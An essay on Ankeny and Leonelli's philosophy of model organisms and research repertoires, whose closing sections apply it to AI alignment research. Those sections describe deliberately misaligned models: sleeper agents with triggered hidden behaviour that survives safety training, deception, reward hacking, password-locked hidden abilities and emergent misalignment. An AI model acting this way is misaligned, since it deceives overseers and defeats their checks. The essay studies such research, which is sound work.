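# Ankeny and Leonelli on model organisms and research repertoires, applied to AI testbeds

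## What makes an organism a model organism?

A model organism is a non-human species that biologists study intensively in the hope that what they learn will hold for other species, especially humans. Standard examples are the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the mouse, baker's yeast and the small weed thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*). Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli, who work in the history and philosophy of biology, have given an influential account of what distinguishes these few species from the many others used in laboratories. They point to both the organism's biology and the habits and institutions of the people who work on it.

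The account bears on artificial intelligence because AI researchers have borrowed the term. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue and answer text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples to change how the model behaves. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and misalignment is its failure. Since 2023, alignment researchers have used "model organisms" to mean AI models that they train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. This work is easiest on a model with open weights, which means its developer has published its learned numbers so that anyone can run and alter it. Whether the name fits depends on what it means in biology, and biologists use it loosely.

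Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, aim to tighten the use of the term "model organism", which was still uncommon in the scientific literature in the late 1980s. It spread with the genome-sequencing projects of the 1990s, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) drew up an official list that grew to thirteen species. By 2010 laboratory manuals were presenting the bat, the yam, the snail and the wallaby as "emerging" model organisms. Usage broadened partly because competitive grant systems pressed researchers to work on a recognised model organism or to argue that their own species was one. An internal NIH study found that projects using model organisms won grants at a higher rate than NIH applications in general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026).

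### Target and scope

In a broad sense, every experimental organism, meaning one that researchers use in the laboratory to study a particular question, is a model of something. Ankeny and Leonelli distinguish two things it can model. Its representational target is the phenomenon researchers use it to study, and its representational scope is the range of other organisms to which they expect the findings to apply.

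Their example is the frog. In the late 1600s the anatomist Marcello Malpighi studied frogs' lungs, which are much simpler than those of mammals but look similar and have a comparable basic structure, particularly where they meet the circulation. His target was respiration and his scope was mammals. Either can change without the other. Other researchers have used the frog to study muscle action, a different target, and a physiologist interested only in frogs could study respiration with a much narrower scope. The biologist Scott Gilbert studies red-eared terrapins because they convert soft tissue into bone as the shell develops, and the findings are good science even if they apply only to turtles.

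Researchers choose a target, but the scope is a claim they make, and it can be false. They often have little evidence for it at the start of a project. Ankeny and Leonelli describe it as a sort of promissory note that has to be redeemed by evidence from outside the project. Most of the later disputes are about what evidence could do that.

### What model organisms have that other laboratory organisms lack

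The species that meet the stricter definition have standardised bodies. They are small, breed quickly and in large numbers, and either mutate readily or are easy to modify genetically. Researchers breed or engineer a standard strain, called the "wild type", and keep it as uniform as they can across generations. They do this mainly for genetic research, so that they can start from a mutant's visible trait and find the gene responsible, and also start from a known gene and find out what it does. The frog *Xenopus* is excellent for studying embryos, but its generation time of nearly three years makes it almost unusable for this genetic work. Ankeny and Leonelli concede that the emphasis on genes is partly an accident of twentieth-century biology. Researchers standardise other experimental organisms too, but only as far as their question requires. Those studying respiration needed frogs of similar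 size and shape, while those interested in how pigeons vary in their behaviour do not need standardised pigeons.

Model organisms also have a research community with shared infrastructure, such as stock centres and databases, and a strong ethos of sharing. Researchers who use the common strains and data are expected to contribute their own promptly; those who work on thale cress speak of "share and survive". Some researchers identify themselves by their animal, as "worm people" or "mouse people". Researchers who study pigeons do not form a community of this kind, since they take their results to societies and journals for behaviour or neurobiology.

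Of the features that distinguish a model organism, Ankeny and Leonelli give most weight to what it represents. Researchers use an experimental organism to study a specific phenomenon, usually within one discipline, and the range of organisms it represents varies from case to case. Researchers who use a model organism aim to understand the whole, intact organism, including its genetics, development and physiology together and, in the longer run, its evolution and ecology. They then aim to use it as a reference point for comparing species, so the range it is intended to represent is wide, potentially covering all living things.

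Ankeny and Leonelli distinguish how a community produces an organism as a resource from how one group uses it in an experiment. This distinction answers the objection that nobody studies a whole worm, since each laboratory works on its nerves or its eggs, much as another laboratory works on the frog's lungs. Worm researchers collectively standardise the animal and accumulate knowledge about all of its traits, which makes it useful to a group with a narrow question.

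Programmed cell death is their best illustration. In this regulated process, some of an organism's cells die, generally to the organism's advantage. Sydney Brenner, Robert Horvitz, John Sulston and others identified key genes that control it in the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists then built on this work to develop a general account of how cells die. They found homologous genes (genes descended from the same ancestral gene) in other species, including humans, and showed that the basic features of the process, in both the dying cell's appearance and its chemistry, are conserved across the plant and animal kingdoms.

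Biologists first learned from the worm which genes to look for, then studied other species and established that the findings applied widely. The case is therefore good evidence that intensive work on one well-understood animal can lead to findings that apply to many species, but weaker evidence that a finding in the worm would by itself have justified a belief about people.

### Why the label should stay narrow

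Ankeny and Leonelli do not draw a sharp line between experimental organisms and model organisms. Species lie along a continuum, because most model organisms began as experimental organisms and acquired their other features gradually. The zebrafish is close to the ideal because its advocates chose it deliberately, around 1990, after watching how research on the worm and thale cress was organised. The chick is further off because it lacks highly standardised stocks. Some microbes with minimal genomes, such as *Mycoplasma genitalium*, take the ideal of a small, simple organism to an extreme, which makes them poor guides to anything complicated. The mouse is hard to place because it is among the most heavily used laboratory animals, yet its community has never fully adopted the ethos of sharing, partly because so much of the work is commercial or clinical.

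Ankeny and Leonelli do not call every laboratory species a model organism because the name implies commitments to standardisation, to building and sharing resources, and to integrated study of the entire organism. Giving the name to a species because it answers one question well would imply commitments that nobody may intend to meet. Much good biology does not need them. Dogs, for example, have large genomes and long generations, which make them difficult for genetics but no less valuable for research on behaviour. In *What makes a model organism?*, Leonelli and Ankeny (2013) add that the model organism approach may be the wrong one where the process of interest is narrowly delimited and researchers can usefully study it in isolation.

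The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term more broadly, for any organism that stands in a modelling relation to something else. It calls a model organism "minimal" if it meets only that condition and "complex" if it also meets demands such as standardisation and community support. The choice of word matters little as long as this distinction is kept. The dispute over the label owed much of its intensity to the fear that the favoured species are crowding out the rest, for which the evidence is mixed. The encyclopedia reports a survey of 817,239 publications in which the share using model organisms fell from around 26–28% in the 1980s to around 21–22% in the 2010s. In the journal *Genetics*, however, the proportion of papers on other organisms has dropped sharply since 1960.

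### What justifies the step to other species?

The biologist Jessica Bolker argued in 1995 that many of the standard species are outliers in the tree of life, and Ankeny and Leonelli report the point without disputing it. The worm and the fruit fly are highly specialised animals, and their gene sequences often differ considerably from those of the corresponding genes in mammals. Biologists had settled on several of these species before they knew how far genes were conserved. This seems to be a serious problem for defining a model organism as one with a very wide scope.

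How much the worm's peculiarities matter depends on the trait. Programmed cell death turned out to be shared very widely despite them. Such results are to be expected because, as Levy and Currie (2015) observe in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, the more basic a mechanism is to an organism's physiology or development, the less likely evolution is to have changed it. They also report a later version of the criticism, by Bolker and Raff, that is harder to answer. Biologists pick species that are easy to experiment on, and such species tend to lack complex life cycles and certain kinds of sensitivity to the environment. The sample is therefore biased on those matters, and more work on the same few animals will not correct it.

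Levy and Currie's larger objection is to the idea that organisms are models in the way equations are. Their example of a theoretical model is one Vito Volterra built in the 1920s. Fishing in the Adriatic had nearly stopped during the First World War, and afterwards predatory fish made up a larger share of the population. Volterra wrote one equation for the prey, which multiply on their own and are eaten by predators, and another for the predators, which increase by eating prey and otherwise die off. He used the equations to show that a halt to fishing would favour the predators. Because he had chosen every term himself, he knew which features the model shared with a real fishery, and he based his inference on that known likeness.

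Levy and Currie treat the fruit fly as a specimen, a sample from the class of things under study, rather than something composed term by term like an equation. They regard extending findings from flies to moths or humans as an empirical extrapolation. One of the two kinds of warrant they describe for it is circumstantial evidence that the class is uniform in the relevant respect. For example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used the giant nerve fibre of a squid to work out how a nerve impulse travels. Earlier work had shown that sodium and potassium act similarly in tissues from cuttlefish, frogs, crustaceans and even algae, so they had grounds to think that the detailed mechanism was shared too.

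The other warrant is shared ancestry, since related species tend to keep the traits of their common ancestor. Nobody has been able to measure the metabolism of a live colossal squid, so the biologists Rosa and Seibel estimated its rate from smaller squid of the same family. The estimate implied that the animal needs far less food than other top predators of the southern oceans, and they inferred that it floats and waits for its prey. Biologists often combine the two warrants, but only this one requires shared ancestry, and Levy and Currie hold that it is unique, or nearly unique, to biology.

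Ankeny and Leonelli reply in their short 2020 book, *Model Organisms*. They agree that assumptions about shared ancestry are essential to this kind of research, but argue that ancestry alone cannot explain when and why biologists come to regard an organism as a useful stand-in, because it leaves out how the research is done.

In Ankeny and Leonelli's account, some biologists favoured thale cress from the 1940s onwards, but it resisted the chemicals that produced mutants in other species, and many switched to yeast, tomato and maize. In 1986, a simple new technique allowed researchers to spray the plant with a bacterium carrying a gene of their choice. Interest soared, although the plant's ancestry had not changed.

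The other history concerns mice in alcoholism research. Mice are reluctant to drink alcohol when they can have water, so researchers had to agree on what would count as an alcoholic mouse. They could not have derived this from the evolutionary relationship between mice and humans. Criteria published in 1979 require the animal to take alcohol by mouth voluntarily, reach a pharmacologically significant level in the blood, be willing to work for more, and develop tolerance and dependence.

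Ankeny and Leonelli say that the organism's plausibility changed in both cases. A model is plausible to the degree that a research community judges that its use is acceptable to at least some peers as a serious scientific tool, and that it fits the knowledge, questions, methods and materials researchers already have. Plausibility rises and falls over time. It does not require success, and they allow that a model may be plausible before there is much evidence for it, as *C. elegans* was in its early days. They doubt that anyone could devise a measure of plausibility.

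Bolker objected to this in a review of *Model Organisms*, arguing that whether a finding carries over to another species depends on how well the biology of the two matches, and "not just how well researchers believe it does so". The objection is right. Plausibility explains why a community takes up an organism and stays with it, but it does not show that the community's inferences are true. Showing that still requires the kinds of evidence that Levy and Currie describe. The two accounts are less opposed than they look, however, since Levy and Currie remark that the background information behind a sound generalisation is easier to get when an organised community collects it.

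### One inference at a time

Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, agrees with Ankeny and Leonelli that model organisms represent, but wants a much more detailed account of how. As they do in their book, he uses a general theory of representation by the philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen. On this theory, a model stands for a target and displays certain properties. A "key" translates those properties into others, which the user ascribes to the target. A map is the simplest case, with its scale as part of the key. A reader can follow the key correctly and still reach a false conclusion if the map is wrong, so both the reading and the map need checking.

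Ankeny and Leonelli treat a field's entire background of knowledge and practice as the key for translating findings from a model organism to its target. Sartori replies that this background can support a claim only once somebody has stated the claim precisely, which takes a "local key" for each inference. For a drug dose, the local key may be little more than an adjustment for body weight. It is subtler for the way DNA folds inside the cell. In vertebrates, a protein called CTCF is the main driver of the folded domains, while the fly's version sits at only 28% of the borders between domains and other proteins probably matter more. A biologist would therefore be wrong to assume that each protein plays the same role in humans as in flies. The function carries over, so the key has to match sets of proteins that do the same job.

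This is a problem for the 2011 account, because if each inference needs its own key, wide scope is not a fixed property of the fly. As a model of DNA folding, the fly has a narrow target, like any experimental organism, so Sartori doubts that model organisms have greater representational power in general. An organism's success in one line of research is a reason to try it in another, but researchers still need to justify the new use.

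Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda (2025), in *Representing with model organisms*, deny that the organism is a model at all and call it a carrier instead. They compare it to the Phillips-Newlyn machine, a hydraulic computer from around 1950 in which water running through pipes and tanks represented money moving through an economy. The machine's frame and pump kept it working but represented nothing. Likewise, they argue, a model drawn from an organism includes only the parts that researchers have picked out and interpreted. The "ABC" model of flower development, which came out of genetic work on thale cress and snapdragons, has three kinds of gene activity. A alone produces sepals, A with B petals, B with C stamens, and C alone carpels. Biologists use the model to represent how flowers form in other species, and it does not include the plant's roots, leaves or ecology.

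If Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda are right, no model has a whole organism as its target, and the feature of model organisms that Ankeny and Leonelli valued most needs restating. One way to restate it is to distinguish producing a resource from using it. The worm community builds up knowledge of an entire animal, and Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda agree that knowledge of the parts a model leaves uninterpreted can be necessary for constructing that model and for joining it to others from the same species. The whole worm then matters as the source of many models, each with its own target and scope.

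## What is a repertoire, and what holds one together?

The worm can be the source of many models only as long as people keep its strains alive, maintain its databases and pay for both. Ankeny and Leonelli call an arrangement that makes this possible a repertoire. In *Repertoires* (2016), they define repertoires as "well-aligned assemblages of skills, behaviors, and material, social, and epistemic components" that a group may use to do a certain kind of science. Using a repertoire affects both the methods and the results of the research.

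The material components include organisms, instruments and laboratories. The social ones include norms, ways of dividing labour, institutions and funding sources. The epistemic ones, which concern knowledge, include theories, concepts and methods. The skills and behaviours are those people need to work with all of these, including training newcomers and winning grants. "Well-aligned" means that the parts fit well enough to work together. Ankeny and Leonelli call this fit "alignment", but "component alignment" is a safer name because the idea is unrelated to AI alignment. A group that had every component but did not know how to combine them would not have a repertoire.

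Leonelli and Ankeny's earlier essay *Repertoires* (2015) gives the example of systems biology, which uses mathematics to study how the parts of living things interact. Its repertoire includes mathematical skill, knowledge of molecular biology, dedicated research centres and funding, and a commitment to sharing data and models. Colleagues do not generally regard a molecular biologist as doing systems biology if she neither knows mathematics nor works with anyone who does. They would also see a modeller who did not share his models as an outsider. Yet people in the field have no obvious theory in common.

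### The departure from Kuhn

Thomas Kuhn's account of how science changes, the best known, does not easily fit a field without a shared theory. Kuhn argued in 1962 that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a framework of theory, methods and model solutions, until a crisis leads to a revolution and a new paradigm. Ankeny and Leonelli keep his idea that the conceptual, social and material sides of research are intertwined. They object that his paradigms are static, and that his choice of cases, such as the Copernican revolution, made theory the measure of change. In their account, change can begin with a new technology, institution or way of organising work, and theory may or may not change with it.

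Kuhn also held that rival paradigms are incommensurable, meaning that scientists have no common standard for comparing them, so a community that adopts one shuts out the others. Ankeny and Leonelli reply that researchers often use several repertoires at once. Some who study model organisms also work in synthetic biology, which tends to rely on standard, modular parts and on joint public and private funding. The norms of model organism research require them to publish data as soon as they have it, but their private sponsors may not allow this. Ankeny and Leonelli report that such researchers no longer know which expectations to follow. A historian looking only for clashes of theory would miss this conflict, because it is about ownership.

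The example also shows why Ankeny and Leonelli count funding and administration as part of the science. They regard decisions about money and management as scientifically significant in the same way as decisions about theory and method. They do not divide scientific practice into "internal" and "external" parts because they think the line is often arbitrary.

### Performing a repertoire and passing it on

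Ankeny and Leonelli took the word "repertoire" from the performing arts. A jazz musician's repertoire consists of songs and the ability to play them with other people. Musicians aim for a performance that is recognisable as the song but original enough to be worth hearing, rather than a reproduction of a perfect version.

Their scientific parallel is research on microbiomes, the communities of microbes living in a particular place. After the Human Microbiome Project, other groups started similar projects on soils, homes, hospitals and the guts of American volunteers. These projects had much in common, including large government grants, cheap DNA sequencing, common data standards and the use of social media to recruit the public. Each project also had to offer its funders something new. Ankeny and Leonelli hold that such variations accumulate as groups re-enact a repertoire, and that repertoires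 change mainly in this way.

Ankeny and Leonelli compare the transfer of a repertoire between research groups to business franchising. The buyer of a franchise gets a tested way of running the business, with training and instructions, and can set it up in a new town. Similarly, a research group that adopts a repertoire does not have to work out from scratch how to organise, fund and publish its work. However, no fee or contract binds the two groups, so their connection is looser and less stable than in business, and the repertoire's creators get little formal credit.

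Some of what passes between groups cannot be written down. Sigmund Freud spread his ideas through books, but his pupils had to learn how to behave towards patients by observation, imitation and practice. They then took psychoanalysis beyond Vienna. Transfer can also be slow. Chris and Shauna Somerville, two leaders of research on thale cress, deliberately borrowed much of their plan from worm researchers, and the plan took two generations of researchers to carry out.

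### The components and how they fit

Aligning the components of a repertoire is difficult because a group controls only some of them. It can choose its materials, technologies and goals, but it has little influence over the funding systems, national policies and norms of the wider field that these have to fit. Participants also need to know who else matters to the work, what those people can do, and what role they themselves are expected to play.

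In the 1990s some of the stock centres for fruit flies closed for lack of money, which temporarily set back research on the fly. Fly researchers lobbied, and two US agencies, the National Science Foundation and the NIH, jointly supported one centre, the one most closely tied to the main fly database. The centre also began to charge its users. The researchers had used their political skills to save a material component of the repertoire, and its link to a digital component probably helped decide which centre survived. The norm of sharing also depended on the outcome, since laboratories can hardly share strains freely if distributing them uses up their own time and money.

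In their 2020 book, Ankeny and Leonelli list the components of the model organism repertoire in three groups.

| Group | Component | What it consists of for model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Organism | Natural traits | Easy to handle, breed and store; suitable size, life cycle and genome; features of interest within reach |
| Organism | Traits brought out in the laboratory | Mutates readily; tolerates laboratory conditions; available in standard strains |
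| Organism | Traits researchers attribute to it | Representational scope and target; power as a genetic tool; basis for comparison; use across disciplines |
| Community | Conceptual commitments | Evolution conserves traits; study the whole organism at several levels, apart from its environment |
| Community | Technologies | Well-developed databases; fit with available instruments |
| Community | Skills and practices | Free exchange of materials and data; movement between subfields; public relations |
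| Community | Institutional organisation | Charismatic leaders; efficient stock centres; shared journals, conferences and committees |
| Community | Funding | Long-term government support and strategies for securing it |
| Broader landscape | Political and social goals | Basic molecular research seen as a foundation for medicine and agriculture |
| Broader landscape | Intellectual property | Free or well-regulated exchange of materials, techniques and data |
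| Broader landscape | Institutional buy-in | Institutions willing to hire, build and invest |

Ankeny and Leonelli say that no component of a repertoire is central, and they do not weight the components. They compiled their list of components from communities that had already succeeded. The list can serve as a checklist for other research, including research on AI, but a missing component does not by itself show that anything is wrong.

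### From stocks to sequences

Laboratories were distributing standard flies in the 1920s and standard mice in the 1930s, but researchers didn't begin to build the model organism repertoire itself until the 1970s. At first they put most of their effort into stock centres, because the rest of the repertoire depended on access to standardised material. A formal centre for worm strains has operated since 1978.

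Once researchers around the world could obtain reliable stocks, the emphasis moved to sharing data and coordinating work, at first on paper. From the 1980s worm researchers used a newsletter to circulate techniques, strains and unpublished results, and in 1988 they published a handbook under the collective name "the Worm Community". It helped that the main British worm laboratory was funded without pressure to publish quickly in journals, so it had less reason to hold results back.

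Sequencing then changed the scale of sharing. The Human Genome Project, the international effort of the 1990s to read all of human DNA, also paid for the sequencing of several model organisms. This gave their communities a common aim and money for online databases as they were outgrowing newsletters. Under the Bermuda Principles, laboratories funded by the project released new sequences every day. Thale cress researchers created their main database in 2000, and the worm community linked its database directly to its strain centre, so that someone reading about a mutant could also order it.

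Each stage made the next one easier, but the work also depended on outside funding. Ankeny and Leonelli describe the funding in those years as highly contingent and unlikely to return on the same scale. They think this is one reason recent "emerging" model organisms are unlikely to acquire the whole repertoire. Advocates of the social amoeba *Dictyostelium* can cite its genome database and stock centre, and advocates of a moss can cite the genomic methods available for it, but few of them claim that their organism represents a very wide range of others.

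### Why the mouse does not fit

More researchers work on the mouse than on any other model organism, yet mouse research never adopted the repertoire. The field had many of the components, including standard strains, a genome sequence, a database and the label "model organism". In 1998, people from the mouse community were even among the five founders of the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do.

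These parts never came to fit together. Most mouse research over the three decades before 2016 took place in private facilities, including those for drug testing, under strict regulation and intellectual property rules. Companies and public institutions competed over possible drugs, which helps explain the community's weak ethos of sharing. Individual laboratories and institutions hold most of the strains, and obtaining one is typically expensive. An online portal helps researchers find strains, but no central stock centre supplies them. Leonelli and Ankeny add that once the mouse genome had been sequenced, the groups that had cooperated on the sequencing returned to their earlier ways of working.

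Mouse research has been enormously productive without the repertoire, so lacking it must have drawbacks other than low productivity. According to Ankeny and Leonelli, at least some mouse researchers concentrate on molecular mechanisms specific to one strain, and complain that poor coordination makes it hard to compare and integrate findings. In the book, Ankeny and Leonelli argue that mouse and worm research differ even where the goals are the same, so the differences are not entirely due to mouse researchers wanting treatments more than a general understanding of the animal. For example, some researchers in both fields study the degeneration of cells with cancer in view, but they still differ in how they communicate, what infrastructure they have and how they relate to other projects.

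This shows that the two communities work differently, but not that a central stock centre would have made mouse research more integrated. Medical aims and commercial money arrived together, and either could explain the narrow focus. The case better supports the weaker claim that a field can have most of the items on the list and still not have the repertoire.

Ankeny and Leonelli draw another contrast from physics. Scientists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, fitted their research to the demands of funders and institutions and went on to discover the Higgs boson. In the United States, the technology, aims, public discourse, funding and policy for a supercollider were never aligned, and the field lost research capacity and changed direction. The account is so brief that it is hard to tell whether "alignment" means anything more than success. The mouse case avoids this problem,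 because anyone can find out who owns the strains and what they cost without knowing how the science turned out.

### What a repertoire costs

A repertoire makes some research easy, which can steer people away from other research. The philosopher Ulrich Krohs calls one form of this "convenience experimentation". Companies mass-produce instruments that yield a narrow range of data, and researchers use them because they are quick and cheap, whether or not they need the data to answer a question. The data can pile up without quality checks, and because there are so many, researchers have a reason to keep exploring them instead of collecting something new.

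Early choices can also be hard to reverse. In the late 1990s the company Affymetrix became the main supplier of DNA microarrays, chips that measure the activity of many genes at once. Its patented chips gave results in standard formats that laboratories could compare, and they became part of the repertoire for studying whole genomes. When competitors brought out chips that were arguably better, researchers had to negotiate a move away from the standard they had adopted.

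Standardisation can also create blind spots. The standard worm strain has adapted to the laboratory, where it appears to have acquired gene variants that affect many of its traits and behaviours, and therefore how researchers should interpret experiments on it. The variants were easy to overlook while everyone used the same strain and treated its surroundings as a constant. Many of the databases still hold little systematic information about experimental conditions.

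Ankeny and Leonelli also warn of "organism imperialism", in which biologists keep using a traditional species because its repertoire is convenient, without asking whether another species would suit their question better. They acknowledge that the work on alcoholic mice may be an example, since some would see its experimental set-ups as ad hoc ways to keep a genetic research programme going.

A group can do good research without a repertoire. Most government research funding goes to projects of one to five years, and Leonelli and Ankeny observe that few of these create a new repertoire. The participants reach their goal and then return to what they know, which Leonelli and Ankeny regard as normal and even necessary. Some innovative work comes from people who resist the dominant repertoire. In Leonelli and Ankeny's view, a repertoire affects how long a community lasts and what kind of knowledge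 it produces.

### Audiences and politics

In *Silent Performances* (2016), Matthew Sample argues that the break with Kuhn is incomplete because the framework still looks at science from the inside. Sample compares repertoires with Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's "sociotechnical imaginaries", which are shared visions of a desirable future that science and technology are supposed to bring about. The comparison shows that the framework discounts the role of the audience, without which a performance makes no sense. It also shows that the framework has no explicit place for the ethical and political imagination that gives people a reason to promote one research programme over another. Sample's first draft presented these as additions that would complete the framework, but the final version leaves open whether to make them, since that depends on what scholars want their work to achieve.

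The charge is not entirely fair to the 2016 paper, which describes members of the public helping to collect and analyse microbiome samples, and funders' expectations influencing what each project offers. The 2020 table goes further, listing political goals, property law and institutional support in its broader landscape group as components of the repertoire itself.

But those entries still describe the world from the position of researchers who need its support. "Public relations skills" treats the public as a source of money and attention. "Fit with political and social goals" records that a match existed, but not who chose the goals or who objected. The book itself reports that critics of the Human Genome Project feared centralised, top-down funding, and speculated that a prestigious national goal was partly a distraction from the failed "war on cancer" and from AIDS. No row of the table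 covers these objections. Recording fit may be enough to explain why a community survived, but Sample's objection is much stronger if the aim is to judge whether the community deserved its support.

### Does a repertoire persist as a whole?

Dietrich and Crowe raise a different difficulty in *Repertoires and the Problem of Piecemeal Change*, a 2018 conference paper. They argue that the components of a repertoire change individually, and that a whole repertoire will rarely persist or change as a unit. They also argue that a community does not need to keep the same components to do successful science, remain stable or retain its identity as a field.

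Dietrich and Crowe examine a network of embryologists between 1921 and 1951. Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted tissue between amphibian embryos and discovered the "Organizer", a region that seemed to coordinate much of the embryo's development. Spemann trained a school of researchers, and after he retired it became a network that reached from England and Finland to Japan, South Africa and Uruguay. The number of repertoires in the network grew as members set up their own programmes in different institutions and countries. Dietrich and Crowe still find the framework valuable because it draws attention to things that studies of scientific change rarely consider, such as communication and the distribution of materials.

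Ankeny and Leonelli can accept most of this. They had already named accumulated variation as the main mechanism of change, and in 2015 they called repertoires "permeable and mutable". Their history of model organisms describes piecemeal change, in which the emphasis moved from stocks to data. More recently, researchers have deliberately become less committed to using uniform animals in uniform conditions. Some now collect wild worms from around the world and study how they differ genetically.

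Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "repertoire" means. Dietrich and Crowe say that repertoires are ubiquitous in science. Ankeny and Leonelli reserve the term for a well-fitted set of practices that other groups can adopt, so they say that many groups have none. One would not expect a loose collection of practices to last as a unit.

The objection also has some force against the stricter sense. Ankeny and Leonelli say that a changing repertoire remains recognisable through its historical lineage, and that none of its components is central. Every component could therefore change in turn and the repertoire would still count as the same one. Saying that a community lasted because its repertoire lasted would then explain very little. Their narrower claim, that particular components depend on one another, is more useful because historians can test it one dependence at a time. The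 results so far suggest that the dependence is a matter of degree. Fly research suffered when stock centres closed. But its stocks have never been as centralised as the worm's, and some are in private hands, yet Ankeny and Leonelli still count the fly community among those that have the repertoire.

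## Are AI models trained to misbehave model organisms in this sense?

AI researchers borrowed the biologists' term but not Ankeny and Leonelli's definition. Evan Hubinger, of the AI company Anthropic, and three co-authors introduced it to alignment research in 2023, proposing to build examples of the failures they most feared. One was deception, in which a model appears to comply with its training but pursues a different goal once it is in use. Another was a kind of reward hacking, in which a model scores well where people check its work but takes harmful shortcuts elsewhere. Hubinger and his co-authors said there was almost no strong evidence about such failures.

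Their scientific reason was that researchers could learn what causes the failures and test remedies on models that definitely had them. Their political reason was that convincing examples would make it easier to ask companies and governments for expensive precautions, such as a pause in building larger models. They planned to produce the ingredients of an AI takeover one at a time and combine them later. If a model lacked an ingredient, such as knowledge of its own situation, researchers could supply it in the prompt. A failure that appears only after heavy steering shows that the behaviour is possible, while one that appears even though the developers were trying to avoid it is evidence that it is likely.

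Hubinger and his co-authors called these models "in vitro" demonstrations. They used the term "model organism" mostly to convey that researchers would create an example of the danger under controlled conditions and study it before it appeared elsewhere. Their plan did not include a standard strain, study of the whole model, or a wide representational scope. One early reader wondered whether "demonstrations of misalignment" would have been a better name.

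### A single planted behaviour

The best-known early examples are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. These language models behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt, and then do something unwanted. The researchers measured the behaviour with and without the trigger, and found that the planted behaviour survived safety training.

Ankeny and Leonelli do not discuss AI, but their distinction between representational target and scope is easy to apply to the sleeper agents. The target is the survival of a hidden behaviour under safety training, and the intended scope is future models that become deceptive without anyone wanting them to. When the sleeper agents were built, nobody could point to a clear example of such a model, so the scope depended even more on future evidence than it usually does in biology.

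Sleeper agents are therefore experimental organisms by Ankeny and Leonelli's criteria, and resemble Malpighi's frogs more than the worm. The researchers had one question, prepared their models as far as that question required, and did not try to understand the rest of each model.

Animal models of human disease are a closer parallel. In *Animal Models of Human Disease* (2024), Sara Green warns against conflating them with model organisms in Ankeny and Leonelli's sense, although many species serve as both. A disease model is intended to apply to a single species, humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jessica Bolker's related distinction between exemplars and surrogates. An exemplar stands for a whole class or lineage, as the zebrafish does for vertebrate embryos. A surrogate substitutes for a specific target and has to respond to interventions as the target would. Medical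 researchers often choose surrogates for their symptoms, even when they don't know the cause of the human disease or can't reproduce that cause in an animal.

A sleeper agent is a surrogate of this kind. Its makers trained it to behave deceptively, but the worry is about deception that arises in some other way. Safety training might affect the two differently, and finding out would take evidence beyond the experiment on the surrogate.

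### How AI researchers sort the cases

The label covers very different things in AI research, and the AI safety researcher Francis Rhys Ward sorts them by purpose in *Three types of model organism*. "Worst-case" organisms make a problem as hard as possible to stress-test a safety method. Ward includes sleeper agents here, and models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. "Natural" organisms come from a realistic change to ordinary training and show how a failure could plausibly arise. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. "Constructed" organisms are attempts to build the feared AI directly, by any available means, to learn how it would behave.

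Each purpose needs a different argument for applying laboratory results to the real world. A constructed organism has to resemble the real case, and Ward suggests building several by independent methods and trusting the behaviours they share. A worst-case organism only has to be harder to deal with than the real case, so that a safety method that works on it should also work on the real case. Ward first described this as a "hope", and one reader replied that hope is a poor basis for security, since such models can show that a failure exists but never that it does not. Ward answered that researchers need good reasons to believe that their organism is harder.

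A 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong stays closer to biology. It would keep "model organism" for models trained the way companies really train them, such as Google's open-weight Gemma models, which many researchers have studied in depth. A model with part of its training removed or altered, such as a language model trained only on text from before 1930, would be a "knockout", after the animals in which geneticists disable a gene to see what changes. Models with a deliberately introduced behaviour, including the sleeper agents, would be "trait" or "pathology" models. The proposal acknowledges that the boundaries between these categories are unclear, because companies also shape their ordinary models on purpose.

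This vocabulary fits Ankeny and Leonelli's account better than current usage does. Many groups can study an ordinary Gemma model from many angles, and a trait model made from it is comparable to a mutant strain. But Gemma's suitability as a model organism doesn't mean that researchers have adopted it as one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, reported that the field had not agreed on which networks should be its equivalent of the fruit fly.

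In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, the neuroscientist Mariya Toneva (2026) also applies the label to ordinary models, but for a different reason. Neuroscientists use language models to study the brain, but they did not design the mechanisms inside them and often do not know what those are. In this respect a language model is more like a mouse than like a set of equations. Toneva's group found that models trained only on text could predict activity in the auditory cortex, which was surprising because the models had not been trained on speech. They could do this because longer written words usually have more sounds. When the researchers removed a model's information about word length, it could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. The researchers were suspicious of the original result only because biologists already understand that part of the brain fairly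 well.

Ankeny and Leonelli's work has had some influence on AI research, though not on the study of misbehaving models. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) proposes using groups of interacting language models to study lifelike processes such as the formation of norms. It lists five properties of a good testbed and takes two from the philosophy of model organisms, citing Ankeny and Leonelli's 2020 book and earlier work by Leonelli. These two are a clearly stated target and scope, and enough standardisation for laboratories to compare their results. Both come from the account of what an organism represents and how researchers prepare it, not from the account of the institutions and funding that make up much of a repertoire.

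### Does a model organism have to be alive?

Ankeny and Leonelli might object to the whole comparison, since they argued in 2011 that this type of model is distinctive to biology. They doubted that anyone could study a non-living thing's development, evolutionary history or genetic make-up, even metaphorically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marcel Weber similarly argues that breeding and genetic engineering do not turn an animal into a machine, because people have only modified something that evolved.

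Development is the easiest of these to find in AI. A language model develops in a fairly literal sense, since it acquires its abilities over the course of training, and researchers can save copies along the way and examine them. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares developmental milestones between training runs that differ only in their random starting point, and between different models. The milestones were very consistent from run to run and highly correlated across models, with small differences in timing.

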